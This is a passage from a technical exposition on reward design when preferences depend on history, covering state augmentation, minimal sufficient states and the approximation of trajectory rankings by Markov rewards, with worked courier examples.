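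Historical discounting also allows preferences to change. In another example, the person gradually comes to value playing every tenth day instead of every day. With η = 0.98, they play on the first day, work for 50 days and then play every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this is worth 3.198, compared with 3.2 for the best plan. With η = 0, they play for the first five days, and the result is worth only 2.635. Either compromise involves some dynamic inconsistency, since the person can abandon earlier plans as the weights change.

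### When variance makes the past matter

A penalty on variance can also make the best action depend on the past, as in the example of Bowling and colleagues in which a random payoff of 0 or 1 comes before a choice between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives an expected total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first payoff gives a total of 1 for certain. If the objective is the expected total minus λ times the variance, choosing the opposite is better when

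1 > 1.5 − 0.25λ,

that is, when λ is above 2.

Adding the first payoff to the state makes this policy possible but doesn't restore independence, because variance measures distance from the mean, which depends on the whole lottery.

Penalizing squared deviations from a fixed target instead of the mean would remove this difficulty. With λ = 4 and a target of 1, a total of x has utility x − 4(x − 1)². Totals of 0, 1 and 2 have utilities of −4, 1 and −2, so choosing the opposite is still best. These preferences satisfy the four axioms, and a state that includes the running total gives them a Markov reward. The target of 1 works here because it is the mean under the best policy. If the first payoff were 10 or 11, the target would have to be 11, so a fixed-target utility can replace the variance penalty only when the environment is known.

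### What enlarging the state can and cannot do

For constant discounts, a clock is enough. *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (2025) notes that a process whose probabilities change over time becomes one with fixed probabilities if each state includes the time step. The same method works for rewards. If t counts the steps so far, the courier who cares about pay and rest can use the scalar reward

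r₁(e) + (5/9)ᵗ r₂(e)

with a fixed discount of 0.9. Multiplying by 0.9ᵗ then gives pay a weight of 0.9ᵗ and rest a weight of 0.5ᵗ, as required.

If discounts vary between events, the number of steps may not determine the weights. Pitis adds one number per objective to the state, which records the product of that objective's multipliers so far divided by the product of the combined multipliers. If we use one objective's multipliers as the combined multipliers, its ratio is always 1 and we don't need to store it. Two objectives then need one additional number, however long the history is.

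The most drastic option is to put the entire history into the state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh formulate memorylessness for trajectories that end in the same state, and if the state contains the whole history, only one trajectory ends in each state. If we then define the preferences of someone who starts in a state as the preferences they would have after the history it contains, memorylessness holds whatever those preferences are.

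Whether preferences are memoryless depends on what we count as the state, so enlarging the state can make the memorylessness axiom trivial. The courier who wants a break only after a fast ride violates the axiom if the café is one state, but not if arriving after a fast ride and arriving after a jam are separate states. The axiom becomes a substantial claim once we fix the state description or limit its size. For example, an interviewer could refute the claim that the courier's preferences depend only on the place, the time and the cargo.

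Even including the full history in the state can't fix violations of the other axioms. Two incomparable jobs remain incomparable, and a lexicographic preference for safety still violates continuity.

*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls policies that use the full history practically impossible over an indefinite time, because the number of histories grows exponentially. It instead uses a compressed state, which the agent updates from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. A full history also never recurs within an episode, so a learner that treats each one as a separate state can't use its experience of one history to judge another. An interviewer trying to find the rewards would likewise need to ask about every history separately.

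Following the best policy can take much less memory than representing the preferences. In the example of work and play, the person only has to remember whether the first day is over, but to rank every possible plan from a given day, they need to know how many days have passed.

### Merging histories that make no difference

In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) uses the preferences themselves to derive how much of the past the state must retain. In this model, a person chooses how much to consume in each of finitely many periods. The physical state follows a Markov chain with finitely many states, which the person's choices don't influence.

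Two histories of the same length count as equivalent if

- they end in the same physical state;
- every plan for the future is exactly as good after one as after the other; and
- they remain equivalent whenever we add the same consumption and the same next state to both.

Complete histories are equivalent if they have the same final utility, so we can work backwards from the end. Merging all equivalent histories gives the new state.

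For example, suppose the past affects someone's preferences only through a habit. The habit starts at 0, and after each period it becomes the average of its old value and that period's consumption. Consuming 4 and then 2 gives habits of 2 and 2. Consuming 0 and then 4 gives habits of 0 and 2. If both histories end in the same physical state, we can merge them, since the habit is 2 in both cases and will stay equal across the two as long as later consumption is the same. We can therefore track the current habit alongside the physical state, instead of a list of past consumption that grows every period.

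The last of the three conditions ensures that we can update the merged state. Without it, we might merge two histories because all plans are equally good after both, and then have to separate them one period later, when the merged state no longer contains the information needed to do so.

Haskell proves that this state is minimal. If another summary of the past includes the physical state, can be updated step by step and supports a recursion for the same utility, then each value it can reach corresponds to exactly one merged state. Such a summary therefore never combines histories that Haskell's construction keeps separate. The result is relative to the chosen utility, because several utilities may represent the same preferences. If no two histories are equivalent, the minimal state is still the full history.

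Haskell's construction can also keep more state than is needed to choose well. Suppose a bad year makes someone less happy with every later plan but doesn't change how they rank those plans. The construction separates histories with the bad year from those without it, because the same plan isn't equally good after both. But someone who only wants to choose the best plan could forget the bad year.

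The theorem has demanding assumptions. The person must be able to compare plans that follow different histories, such as a modest plan after a good year and a generous one after a bad year. These comparisons must be complete, transitive and continuous in both the history and the plan. The other axioms are:

- Dynamic consistency: if one plan for the future is at least as good as another in every possible next state, it is at least as good now.
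- Terminal compatibility: preferences in the last period agree with a given final utility.
- Compensated monotonicity: consuming more now is better if all later utilities stay the same.
- Weak separability: the amount consumed now doesn't affect the ranking of the risks that follow, as long as those risks have the same utilities.

Haskell also assumes that every risky continuation is as good as some available plan whose utility is the same in every next state. Continuity rules out lexicographic preferences, so the construction doesn't cover the vector rewards that absolute priorities require. But Haskell doesn't assume independence, so the recursion needn't use expected values. Dynamic consistency partly replaces independence, much like the one-way condition of Colaço Carr and colleagues, by ensuring that improving a continuation doesn't make the whole plan worse.

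The merged state is enough for planning only if the available choices also depend on nothing else. If two histories lead to the same preferences but leave different amounts of money, for example, the state has to include the money. If the available choices also form closed sets that vary continuously with the merged state, working backwards from the last period gives a policy that is optimal among all policies that use the full history.

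The past can matter because it changes what people expect or what they want. Under further conditions, Haskell splits the memory into a belief part, which affects how the person evaluates risk, and a taste part, which affects how they value current consumption and the future. A courier who has seen several jams may expect another, while one who has grown used to long breaks may want more of them. We might not be able to tell which part is responsible from behaviour alone, and the split depends on how we match up memories across physical states.

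### Approximating the past with a Markov reward

If the exact state is too large, we might settle for a Markov reward that is nearly right. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, study this approximation for people who rank trajectories of a fixed length but may find some incomparable. They do not assume preferences between lotteries, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires.

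They first represent the ranking by giving each trajectory a utility vector. One trajectory is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on every coordinate. The minimum number of coordinates is the smallest number of complete rankings whose shared comparisons are exactly those the person makes. They prove that constructing a utility with this minimum number of coordinates is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. If more coordinates are acceptable, a fast method can construct a utility with as many coordinates as there are trajectories in the largest set where no two are comparable.

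Even a complete ranking of trajectories often doesn't determine which of two policies is better. Suppose policy A produces the best of three trajectories half the time and the middle one otherwise, while policy B produces the best one 80% of the time and the worst one otherwise. If the trajectories have utilities of 4, 2 and 0, A has an expected utility of 3 and B has 3.2. Lowering the worst trajectory's utility to −2 leaves A at 3 but reduces B to 2.8. Drago and colleagues therefore say that one policy dominates another only if it is better under every utility that fits the ranking. For a complete ranking, one policy is at least as good as another under all these utilities exactly when, for every n, it has at least as high a chance of producing one of the n best trajectories. Neither policy dominates in this example, because B is more likely to produce the best trajectory but A is more likely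 to produce one of the best two.

For incomplete rankings, this condition must hold for every complete ranking that fits the person's comparisons. It does if, for every set of trajectories that contains everything better than its members, A is at least as likely as B to produce a member. Only the set on which A does worst relative to B needs to be tested, and an efficient minimum-cut algorithm can find it. Drago and colleagues conjecture that the check is computationally hard because there can be an enormous number of complete rankings, but this method is efficient in the number of trajectories. That number can itself grow exponentially with trajectory length.

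The last step is to find rewards whose totals are as close as possible to the utilities. The rewards can depend on the step number, so they reproduce two different constant discounts exactly. In other cases, the method minimises the sum of squared errors. If that sum is η and the utility is scalar, the best policy under the fitted reward falls short of the true optimum by at most 2√η.

We can apply this to the courier who wants a break after a fast ride but not after a traffic jam, using the break-even probabilities as utilities.

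| Trajectory | Utility | Closest total of separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| (fast, break) | 1 | 0.875 |
| (fast, go) | 0.8 | 0.925 |
| (jam, go) | 0.3 | 0.175 |
| (jam, break) | 0 | 0.125 |

Every error is 0.125, so η = 0.0625 and the loss is at most 0.5. The fitted reward is 0.05 higher for going on than for taking a break, so the courier always goes on. With an 80% chance of a fast ride, this policy is worth 0.70, compared with 0.80 for always taking a break and 0.86 for the best policy. The fit leads to a worse policy than always taking a break because it weights all four trajectories equally, even though jams are rare.

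The method of Drago and colleagues takes only the ranking as input and fits the utilities together with the rewards, with 1 for the best trajectory, 0 for the worst and a gap of at least ε between neighbours. For the courier, the fitted utilities would be 1, 1 − ε, ε and 0, which make the choice at the café almost irrelevant. The squared error is then only ε², and the loss is guaranteed to be at most 2ε, or 0.02 when ε = 0.01. But the fitted rewards for a break and for going on are now equal, so they permit always going on, which still loses 0.16 under the utilities in the table. The guarantee holds for the fitted utilities, and we can't tell from a ranking of trajectories whether those match the courier's preferences between lotteries.
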